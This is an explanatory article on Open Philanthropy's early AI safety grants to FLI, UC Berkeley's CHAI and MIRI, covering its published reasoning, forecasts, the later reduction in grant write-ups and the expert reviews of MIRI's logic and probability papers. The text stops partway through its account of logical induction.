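# Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its early AI safety grants, 2016–2018

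## How did Open Philanthropy explain its early AI grants, starting with the Berkeley center?

In 2016 and 2017, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was becoming the largest funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

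In its early years, Open Philanthropy publicly explained most of its grants, which few funders do. In write-ups on its website, staff described what each grant was for, why they thought it was worth making and often what worried them about it. The first large AI grants went to a new research center at UC Berkeley, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mathematical work on AI safety, and to the AI company OpenAI. Staff published critical reviews of MIRI's papers, disclosed their personal ties to people at OpenAI and recorded a numerical forecast for the Berkeley center.

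### Why AI, and who decided

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive, made the public case for working on AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term transformative AI for systems that bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One example he gave was AI that could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human labor. He was moderately confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%.

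He had learned little from expert surveys and trend lines, so he relied on long discussions with the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends and acknowledged that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of the field. Much of his reasoning rested on undocumented conversations, so readers could follow his general approach but not retrace his estimate.

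Karnofsky then argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for making the subject a major priority that year. He worried about misuse of powerful AI and about accidents, in which a capable system pursues a goal its designers specified badly. His longest-standing doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance. He answered that some technical problems already looked workable, and that funders could also support field-building, which means spending money more to increase the number and standing of people working on a subject than to obtain a particular result. Even if the early research produced nothing useful, a larger pool of technically strong people thinking about the risks could matter later. He already listed academic centers among the things to fund.

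He also worried that publicity might provoke premature regulation, and that he and his colleagues might be in an echo chamber with their advisors and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation. To test the second worry, staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, and 25 agreed. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but this result is weakened because a few prominent researchers they suspected of skepticism had declined to talk.

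Daniel Dewey, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became the program officer for AI risk. Nick Beckstead, a research analyst who had also worked at the institute, took part in the earliest AI grant decisions and later investigated one of the largest grants. Their personal views counted for a lot by design. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy's process put major weight on the judgment of individual leaders and program officers.

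### The precedent of 2015

Before funding the Berkeley center, Open Philanthropy made a $1,186,000 AI grant in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit that was distributing research money from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams had applied for about $6 million. The grant let FLI fund every proposal that its review panel had ranked among the strongest, and 37 projects went ahead.

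Open Philanthropy published its complaints about FLI alongside its praise. Its staff felt that FLI had sometimes held back from pointing out problems because it was both raising money from Open Philanthropy and working with it as a partner. Staff had also found noticeably fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's figures implied. They took the blame for a misunderstanding over the press announcement. The original version of the write-up, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), also lists many personal connections. Dewey, who was then helping FLI run the competition, was a friend and former coworker of Beckstead, who took part in the decision. One applicant was a paid advisor to Open Philanthropy.

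Staff had promised to report back publicly, and did so about eighteen months into the projects. Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to add money. Judging by first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than hoped. Howie Lempel, the program officer who had handled the grant, thought its benefits were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time. Staff mostly did not name the projects, to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot check these assessments.

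Staff had become more concerned about researchers who describe their work as AI safety but do what they would have done anyway. This was one of the lessons, and it is relevant to field-building through universities generally.

### The Berkeley write-up

Before that follow-up, Open Philanthropy had made a much bigger commitment to academia. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined him as co-investigators and collaborators. The center planned to work on value alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. One approach was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behavior, for instance as recorded in text and video. Another topic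 was how to specify goals that depend on words such as "health" and "death", which no formula fully defines.

In its write-up, Open Philanthropy justified the center by its expected effects on the field and said little about whether the research would succeed. It argued that a center would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and would let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it. It also argued that a well-funded group at a major university would help establish the work as a normal part of machine learning. This last point addressed a problem Karnofsky had described a few months earlier, that there was little overlap between the small organizations worried about AI risk and people with experience in mainstream AI research.

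The evidence for this strategy was thin. Open Philanthropy cited its own unfinished study of field-building, which had given staff the impression that new academic centers were a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build fields. That may well be true, but it describes only the successful efforts. If failed efforts funded centers just as often, funding a center would not predict success. The write-up gives no figures for either group. In a later talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey said that field growth was not certain to be the right strategy but at least gave the team something to measure.

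The case for Russell himself was stronger. He had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and staff knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks they cared about. They also thought he was a good communicator and well regarded in the field. Some later evidence supports this case. In the FLI follow-up, staff reported that Russell had pressed for safety-related language in a call for proposals by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of academic computer science. They also reported that they now thought academics like him had more influence on such agencies than they had assumed.

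Open Philanthropy also considered whether the center would have been funded anyway. Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of that money already had a use or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funds. He had also applied to the NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the NSF's answer because the final deadline for proposals was not until January 2017, a decision would take at least a few months more, and competition for those grants was stiff. There was little danger of giving too much, since Russell thought the center could eventually spend about $7 million a year.

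Unlike the FLI write-up, this one has no section on risks or reservations. It also doesn't name a grant investigator (the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends it).

### A forecast at even odds

Early in 2016, Open Philanthropy had begun putting probabilities on its expectations so that it could later check how good its judgment had been. It recorded one forecast for CHAI, a 50% chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors considered reasonably good.

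Both conditions had to hold. The second looks easy to meet, since only one advisor had to be favorable and Open Philanthropy chose the advisors. Most of the uncertainty was probably about money. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so if the center spent it evenly, about $900,000 a year had to come from elsewhere, and staff knew of no other funder likely to give substantially in the near future. The NSF award would have brought in $700,000 to $1 million a year, roughly enough to fill the gap. So the forecast seems to have depended mostly on whether Russell would find a second large funder, and much less on whether the center would enlarge the field, which was the reason for the grant.

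The forecast came due in August 2018, but Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the result. Its *Internal Forecasts* page lists no individual outcomes. CHAI's 2018 spending also seems not to be public, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

Even a published answer would have told readers very little about Open Philanthropy's judgment, because the CHAI forecast was a single prediction at 50%. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 50% likely happen about half the time and the things they call 80% likely happen about four times in five, which can only be checked over many forecasts. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, can be calculated for a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 50% forecast like the one about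 CHAI scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Open Philanthropy did eventually publish a study of its forecasts in bulk. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Calibration was reasonably good overall, except for predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Those came true only slightly more than half the time, but only eight had been scored. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything. Prieto attributed this to low resolution, meaning that staff rarely moved far from even odds in the right direction, perhaps because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

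Even these figures may be unreliable, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Staff normally score a grant's predictions when the grant comes up for renewal. CHAI's grant came up for renewal in 2021, so someone at Open Philanthropy has probably marked the 2016 forecast true or false.

### Writing less

CHAI announced its funding on 29 August 2016. Eighteen days later, in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant, though it would still do so for many. *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant* confirms that in-depth write-ups had been the norm until then.

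His main reason was that the real grounds for the organization's decisions had become too hard to convey, because they lay increasingly in its staff's expertise and private conversations with advisors. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk and still produced only a broad outline. Publicity was also risky in contested areas. Opponents could learn a grantee's plans, hostile readers might harass staff, and misreadings could damage the organization's standing with the experts it relied on. AI was one of his examples, because some people would mistake the work for alarmism and others for infatuation with technology.

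Karnofsky also thought the benefits of publishing had shrunk, because readers who could not see the full case seldom offered useful criticism and the best feedback came from specialists whom staff could ask directly. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since publishing less leaves outsiders with even less to criticize. It is also in tension with his worry about echo chambers, because the specialists closest to staff were the most likely to share their assumptions.

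Program officers had also stopped writing a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. Other staff now wrote a separate public version, which is why many later write-ups open with a note that the investigator reviewed the text but did not write it. Grantees commonly reviewed the text before publication too, as UC Berkeley staff did for the CHAI write-up and FLI staff did for theirs. Open Philanthropy had long accepted a grantee's discomfort as a reason to write very little. The absence of reservations in a write-up is therefore weak evidence that nobody had any.

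CHAI's later grants show how far the practice shifted.

| Recommendation | Amount | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, launch of the center | $5,555,550 over five years | About 900 words, with a budget discussion and a forecast |
| 2019, supplement | $200,000 over two years | Three sentences |
| 2021, renewal | $11,955,246 over five years | Three sentences, plus a note that the amount changed in April 2024 |

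Open Philanthropy said only that the $200,000 supplement, which Dewey investigated, would support research by graduate students and postdocs. Dewey also investigated a separate $250,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with CHAI, to hire engineers for the collaboration. Open Philanthropy gave one sentence of reasoning for this grant, writing that conversations with professors and students suggested CHAI would make more progress with more engineering support.

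The renewal is harder to excuse because it was more than twice the size of the original grant, Beckstead investigated it, and five years of results were available by then. Open Philanthropy wrote that the larger commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. It did not say whether the center had drawn new people into the field, which was the whole argument in 2016, or how the forecast had turned out. The FLI grant, about a tenth the size, had received a frank public review. Staff may well have done a similar internal review of CHAI, and the 2016 policy allowed them to keep it private.

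The organization still usually published short summaries until mid-2025, when it stopped producing individual grant pages. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that the organization had early on published notes from nearly every expert conversation, but that such "radical transparency didn't scale well" as it grew. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund now keeps a database of the vast majority of its grants.

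Karnofsky's 2016 posts remain on the renamed Coefficient Giving site, some with a notice that their content may be outdated. The site also links to the organization's grant summaries from 2012 to mid-2025. The original web addresses are less reliable. According to Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy* entry, the address of a 2019 MIRI grant led to a general list of funds in March 2026. Stored copies contain the full text of the CHAI and FLI write-ups.

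## What did the reviewers say about MIRI's papers in 2016?

Open Philanthropy wrote far more about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute than about the Berkeley center, partly because donors had long found MIRI's work hard to judge. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote about the dangers of advanced AI and held conferences on them. In 2013 it took its current name and turned to technical research, working outside the universities. Its main research agenda, Agent Foundations, is a mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could make a very capable AI system reliable without understanding how it reasons, and thought the theory of good reasoning still had basic gaps.

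One of these gaps is logical uncertainty. Someone who has not computed the 10^100th decimal digit of pi would sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires certainty about everything that follows from what one already knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. *Logical Induction* (2016), a later MIRI paper, traces this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Another gap is reflective reasoning, or how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

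### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. It asked for the selection to favor work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire at MIRI would do valuable work and because some older papers might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisors. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei wrote the internal reviews, two for each of the four results that existed in writing. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the external reviewers. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it.

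Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. At the end, he, Nick Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

Only part of the review process is public. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external and four internal reviews. It omits the reviews of an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, which were very mixed, and those of logical induction. Only three of the four advisors allowed publication, so one internal review is missing for each of the two published papers on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy also gave only high-level conclusions from its discussions and said it planned to write more.

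Beckstead asked the external reviewers whether the work was well argued, new, hard to do and significant for understanding how to reason with limited powers of deduction. He did not ask them about AI risk. Only the advisors judged whether the work would help make AI safer, and three of them were the close friends Karnofsky had relied on for his views about AI. According to MIRI (2016), all four advisors had also just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper setting out research problems much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's. Their judgment of MIRI may well have been right, but nobody outside this group checked whether the work would make AI safer.

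*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, answers 24 passages from the reviews. Soares also published predictions he had sent to Beckstead before the reviews began.

### A proof system that trusts systems like itself

Suppose a program can replace itself with a new version but must never break a safety rule. One internal reviewer gave the example of an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before each replacement, the old version should check a proof that the new one obeys the rule. It must also verify that the new version will check its own successors properly. This is difficult because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot establish in general that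 whatever it proves is true.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, got around this with an extra assumption. They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), and worked with a copy of the logic formalized inside itself. Earlier work had shown that anything provable in the inner copy is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar built a particular model and an automatic method for showing that statements mean the same thing in that model as in the outer logic. A proof of a statement in the inner logic then shows that the statement is true in the outer one.

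This approach requires assuming that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an extremely large kind of infinity. The inner logic cannot reuse the assumption, so one cardinal supports only one step of trust. For longer chains, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed a series of such cardinals. If *n* of them are enough to prove a statement in the inner logic, the statement is true outside it as long as *n* + 1 exist. The user can choose any finite number of steps, but must do so in advance.

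MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explained why the two researchers had built this in software. Fallenstein worried that people who studied only the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties were, and the project did run into problems that were not obvious from earlier theoretical work.

The external reviewer was impressed. As far as the reviewer knew, this was the first general-purpose proof system to support a tower of self-reasoning of any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people could start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. They also seemed to have no proof checker running inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed and said the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed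 work.

This was the most favorable of the five external reviews and the only one of this paper, because Open Philanthropy had struggled to find anyone with the right background. Both internal reviewers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical quality, although one thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. The paper's good technical marks therefore depend heavily on one reviewer's judgment.

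### Probabilities for unproved statements

Logicians call a set of probabilities coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up properly. A computer with limited time can't meet this standard, since the output of any computation that finishes is a theorem. Requiring coherence only in the limit of unlimited computation is too weak, because a program could then assign any probabilities to the possible values of a digit of pi until it computed that digit.

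Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a condition between the two. It applies to endless lists of statements that a program can write out quickly, in time bounded by a fixed power of the position *n* in the list. For example, entry *n* could hold ten claims, that digit number 10^*n* of pi is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9. Exactly one of them is true. If *M*ₙ is the probability that the method assigns at stage *n*, inductive coherence requires that

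*M*ₙ(the digit is 0) + *M*ₙ(the digit is 1) + … + *M*ₙ(the digit is 9) → 1 as *n* grows.

Similarly, if a fast program lists only theorems, the probabilities the method assigns them must approach 1, even if their proofs grow too quickly for the method to keep up. The method must learn such patterns before it can settle the individual cases.

A method could still satisfy the equation while giving 91% to a 7 and 1% to every other digit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their condition does not guarantee 10% for an unknown digit. One external reviewer used the same example and described the 10% as part of what the paper was trying to achieve. That summary was somewhat generous, even though the reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by the paper.

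Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a method can meet their condition by constructing one. It generates random programs, treats their outputs as mathematical claims, and rejects any that it can show to conflict with claims it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that the method eventually accepts it. The other external reviewer pointed out that the running time is double-exponential. If stage *n* took 2^(2^*n*) steps, for instance, stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 quintillion.

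This reviewer's deeper objection was that the guarantees hold only in the limit. Someone who has to act early cannot tell how far the current probability is from its final value, and the reviewer suspected that no algorithm could. The internal reviewer made a related point about safety, that a system could meet the condition and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. Both external reviewers also wanted a better case for the approach. One saw no reason to choose these particular conditions, and the other asked for natural examples in which the new method beat older ones.

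Soares conceded the lack of examples. On speed, he answered that existing theories of ideal induction cannot be computed, so he saw a "doubly exponential" algorithm as progress mainly because it was computable. That is a fair defense of a first theoretical step. It is a weaker answer to the objection about limits, because an engineer whose system has to act by a deadline can't rely on a guarantee with no time limit. Soares said he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of reasoning, and he never presented the algorithm as practical.

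### Predictions whose answers come late

*Inductive Coherence* deals with logical relationships between claims. A program can instead learn sensible odds for a digit of pi by observing how often each digit occurs. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies this kind of learning, in which a program predicts the results of large computations from those of smaller ones. This is difficult because larger computations take longer, so the answers arrive later and later.

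The standard approach is to combine several forecasters' predictions, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. A simplified version of the paper's main example shows how delays can make this fail. Suppose one toss of a fair coin settles the next 10 outcomes, a second toss settles the next 100 and a third the next 1,000, and nobody sees a run's results until it is over. One forecaster always predicts heads, one always predicts tails, and one always says 50%, which is the best anyone can do. If the third toss comes up heads, the first forecaster is credited with 1,000 correct predictions for one lucky guess. These outweigh all the earlier results, so the weighted average becomes almost certain of heads even though the next toss is still 50-50.

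EvOp, an algorithm by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, compares forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next prediction. Each outcome then counts only once, so luck evens out. They proved that EvOp's predictions converge on those of an ideal forecaster if the candidates include one. The spacing makes EvOp extremely slow, and they wrote that it was an understatement to call their bounds on its speed weak.

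The first external reviewer found gaps in the proof of a result then numbered Lemma 7, that an ideal forecaster's score can never get too much worse than any rival's. The main theorem relied on this lemma. The proof treated the number of comparisons so far as fixed, although it depends on chance. It also assumed without argument that the sequence of predictions and answers was a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one. The reviewer could not confirm the result but suspected that considerable effort would repair it. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor posted clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper. The revised proof handles each possible number of comparisons separately and adds up the probabilities, much as the reviewer had proposed.

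The same reviewer asked why the researchers had not used the simplest standard method, the exponentially weighted average, in which a forecaster's weight shrinks exponentially with its errors. Soares replied that the coin example was designed to make this method fail, and that it still fails if older evidence counts for less. His argument seems the stronger one, because anyone can follow the example and see the weights swing.

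The second external reviewer thought the paper added very little and that any competent graduate student could derive its main results in "a day or two". The first had estimated that a junior professor or postdoc who knew the area would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The lower estimate is doubtful because the second reviewer took the main result to be that the algorithm finishes in finite time, which is a much weaker claim than the convergence theorem. The second reviewer also knew of no other work on unbounded delays, whereas the first cited a 2013 paper whose results already covered them. Soares nevertheless agreed with almost all of the second, harsher review, including that the algorithm was easy to come up with.

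He defended the two papers on logical uncertainty by saying that neither was compelling alone. The simplest way to respect logical relationships had turned out to conflict with the simplest way to learn from frequencies, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The external reviewers each saw only one paper, so they had little chance to assess this connection.

Open Philanthropy concluded from the five results together that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It described most of the work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

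### Would it make AI safer?

The advisors were no more enthusiastic about the work's usefulness for safety. One called the HOL paper about as promising as other research they had seen proposed, and another called it less promising than usual. The published internal reviews rated each of the other two papers somewhere between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual". The HOL paper, which did best on technical quality, therefore did only slightly better on usefulness for safety, if at all.

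Their main argument was about what future AI systems would be like. One advisor expected them to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but don't work by proving theorems. Another thought people would probably have to train systems to reason well and test how reliable they were. Limits on what a logic can prove about itself would then matter little. The advisors also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

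Soares did not expect practical AI systems to be theorem provers either. He answered that a heuristic approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method would fail, the approximation probably won't work very well. Self-reference also causes trouble outside formal logic, so heuristics don't automatically remove the problem, but this doesn't show that anyone needs a theory of the ideal case to build a safe system. Soares himself noted that people more or less manage to trust their own reasoning, and they do so without one.

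He thought the real disagreement was about two other questions. Compared with the advisors, he thought it much harder to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Neither reviews of individual papers nor his replies could settle these questions. The internal reviewer of the delays paper also said that MIRI tried hard to find the right model of the world for a system to use, while the reviewer would assume that the model was wrong somewhere and make the system robust to the error. The reviewer still thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's approach.

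### Soares's predictions and the choice of papers

Before the reviews, Beckstead had asked Soares how likely reviewers were to find each paper "good", "bad" or "meh". Soares warned that he had not thought hard about his numbers. The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on what they wrote.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Published external reviews |
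|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two meh |
| Delays paper | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two bad |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One good |

Multiplying each probability by the number of reviews gives the totals Soares should have expected: 0.66 "good" (2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.10), 2.99 "meh" and 1.35 "bad". The actual counts were one good, two meh and two bad, which is reasonably close for five reviews. Some readers might instead call one review of *Inductive Coherence* bad, or the first review of the delays paper meh.

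His predictions about the individual papers were less accurate. He had given the HOL paper only a 10% chance of the good review it got, and had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. But he correctly predicted complaints that the delays paper ignored standard simplifications. MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, and said they mostly matched his low-confidence predictions.

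Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had gone further in an email that Soares excerpted. He wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looked like greater conceptual clarity, and that techniques useful in a real AI would probably have very simple cores. He thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would believe they could have come up with the idea themselves, and he took complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still flailing. On this view, the difficulty that impressed the HOL reviewer was not a merit, nor was "a day or two" a criticism. It also implies that reviewers would be unimpressed whether MIRI was succeeding or failing, so their opinions are hardly evidence either way. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem but saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

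The choice of papers made the technical verdict harder to interpret. Soares had told Beckstead that a different paper was more likely to impress reviewers, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good". That paper, *A formal solution to the grain of truth problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), dealt with agents that learn about one another. Such agents can go wrong unless each gives some probability to the strategy the others are actually using. Soares listed the paper among MIRI's top five results, counting the two logical uncertainty papers as one. Open Philanthropy counted them separately and did not review the grain of truth paper.

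Open Philanthropy's rule about Christiano may explain why it left out the grain of truth paper, since he had co-written an earlier paper on the same problem with Taylor and Fallenstein. Open Philanthropy described the five results as among MIRI's best, but Soares gave one of them an 8% chance of a good external review. Including the grain of truth paper might have improved the technical verdict somewhat, though even Soares's estimate left a good review of it far from certain. It would probably have affected the safety verdict less, because the advisors' doubts were about the agenda as a whole.

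## Why did Open Philanthropy fund MIRI despite its doubts, and then give more?

Open Philanthropy's staff had likened the reviewed work to an unsupervised graduate student's, and their advisors thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. Despite these reviews, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the coming year. The grant, announced in September 2016, was the largest MIRI had received up to then (MIRI, 2016).

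### Choosing $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI was spending roughly $2 million a year at the time. Staff decided against the larger grant because of their doubts about Agent Foundations, but they thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible.

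Because the range was so wide, Open Philanthropy chose the amount that would best signal its attitude toward MIRI. This was about what it expected to give strong academic grantees, though not the very strongest, and it added that MIRI's research alone did not merit the comparison. The signal mattered because other donors were waiting for a verdict on MIRI. But an amount chosen this way has little to do with what MIRI could have achieved with more or less money.

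Staff chose to give MIRI something largely because they doubted their own assessment of it. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Paul Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Staff suggested that he might understand the subject better than the others, but he had also written papers with MIRI researchers, which could explain his optimism just as well.

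Staff also valued having some researchers who expected standard safety methods to fail and looked for the ways they might. Traditional funders were unlikely to pay for such work. Staff guessed that people would do more good at the leading AI labs, but MIRI mostly wasn't drawing them away from those labs. MIRI had just started a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, which was too recent to review.

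Open Philanthropy also had reasons to fund MIRI that didn't depend on the quality of its papers or on whether Agent Foundations led anywhere. MIRI had been writing in depth about the value alignment problem since at least 2001, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors generally agreed that it deserved some money for that. It had also helped start two other Open Philanthropy grantees. Finally, MIRI's senior staff had put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to pay them for it.

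However, staff thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it because they might be associated with MIRI. They also mentioned unprofessional behavior. This was a serious objection for a funder that was trying to make the subject respectable through the Berkeley center. Also, only one MIRI researcher, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience with machine learning.

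Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and that it would likely reassess it more deeply after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger case for the research that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit, which is a very loose condition.

### Dewey's 10 percent

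In mid-2017 Daniel Dewey published a fuller account of the doubts under his own name on a forum for effective altruists. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) examined the core of Agent Foundations, the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of his draft. He published it anyway, saying that some of it was very likely wrong but he wasn't sure which parts.

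Dewey and his colleagues tried at length to write down a detailed case for this work, but in the end he settled on a simple one. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. If its designers fundamentally "don't know what we're doing", they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. They therefore need a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason. Dewey compared this case to the one for basic science, since it doesn't depend on any particular failure.

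He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that a complete theory would fit the systems people would build. He knew of no case where one had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it was a useful source of inspiration, which is a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

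Dewey also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm for highly reliable agent design as evidence against it. He acknowledged that MIRI's work on decision theory had also won few supporters among philosophers, though he was fairly sure it was good. But he could blame social dynamics and poor communication for that, because a few philosophers who had examined the work seriously had told him it was a significant advance. He had no comparable testimony from AI researchers about highly reliable agent design.

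He thought the work had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it matured and people did relatively little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research, but did not show how he got the lower number.

The alternative Dewey had most in mind was training AI systems directly to reason as people do in demonstrations, or in ways that people approve of. Such a system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that humans endorsed. It might also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Dewey took much of this from Christiano's writing and called his own arguments "pretty loose", but he thought the approach suited existing AI research so well that he would be very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced systems.

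Nate Soares replied that the summary of MIRI's case was decent but too focused on unforeseen dangers. He had in mind small early choices that cause major problems later. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He did not think AI code had to be free of bugs, and expected that a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work. He cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes to argue that theory helps. These are good examples of basic theory that engineers came to rely on, but they don't show that engineers would come to rely on MIRI's.

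Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to criticize it. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticize because he was already writing code for them. He added that MIRI's best method for logical uncertainty would have reliability problems much like those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve them too.

Dewey wanted the work to continue because a 10% chance was worth something and few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. A few months later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times the previous yearly rate.

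### A market in mathematical claims

The biggest change was in the reception of logical induction, the result that MIRI had kept confidential during the 2016 review. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by treating the probabilities as prices of hypothetical shares. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day is the probability the method assigns to the statement. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover keeps adding to the list of proved statements.

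The traders in this market are computer programs that run reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every outcome the theorem-prover has not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

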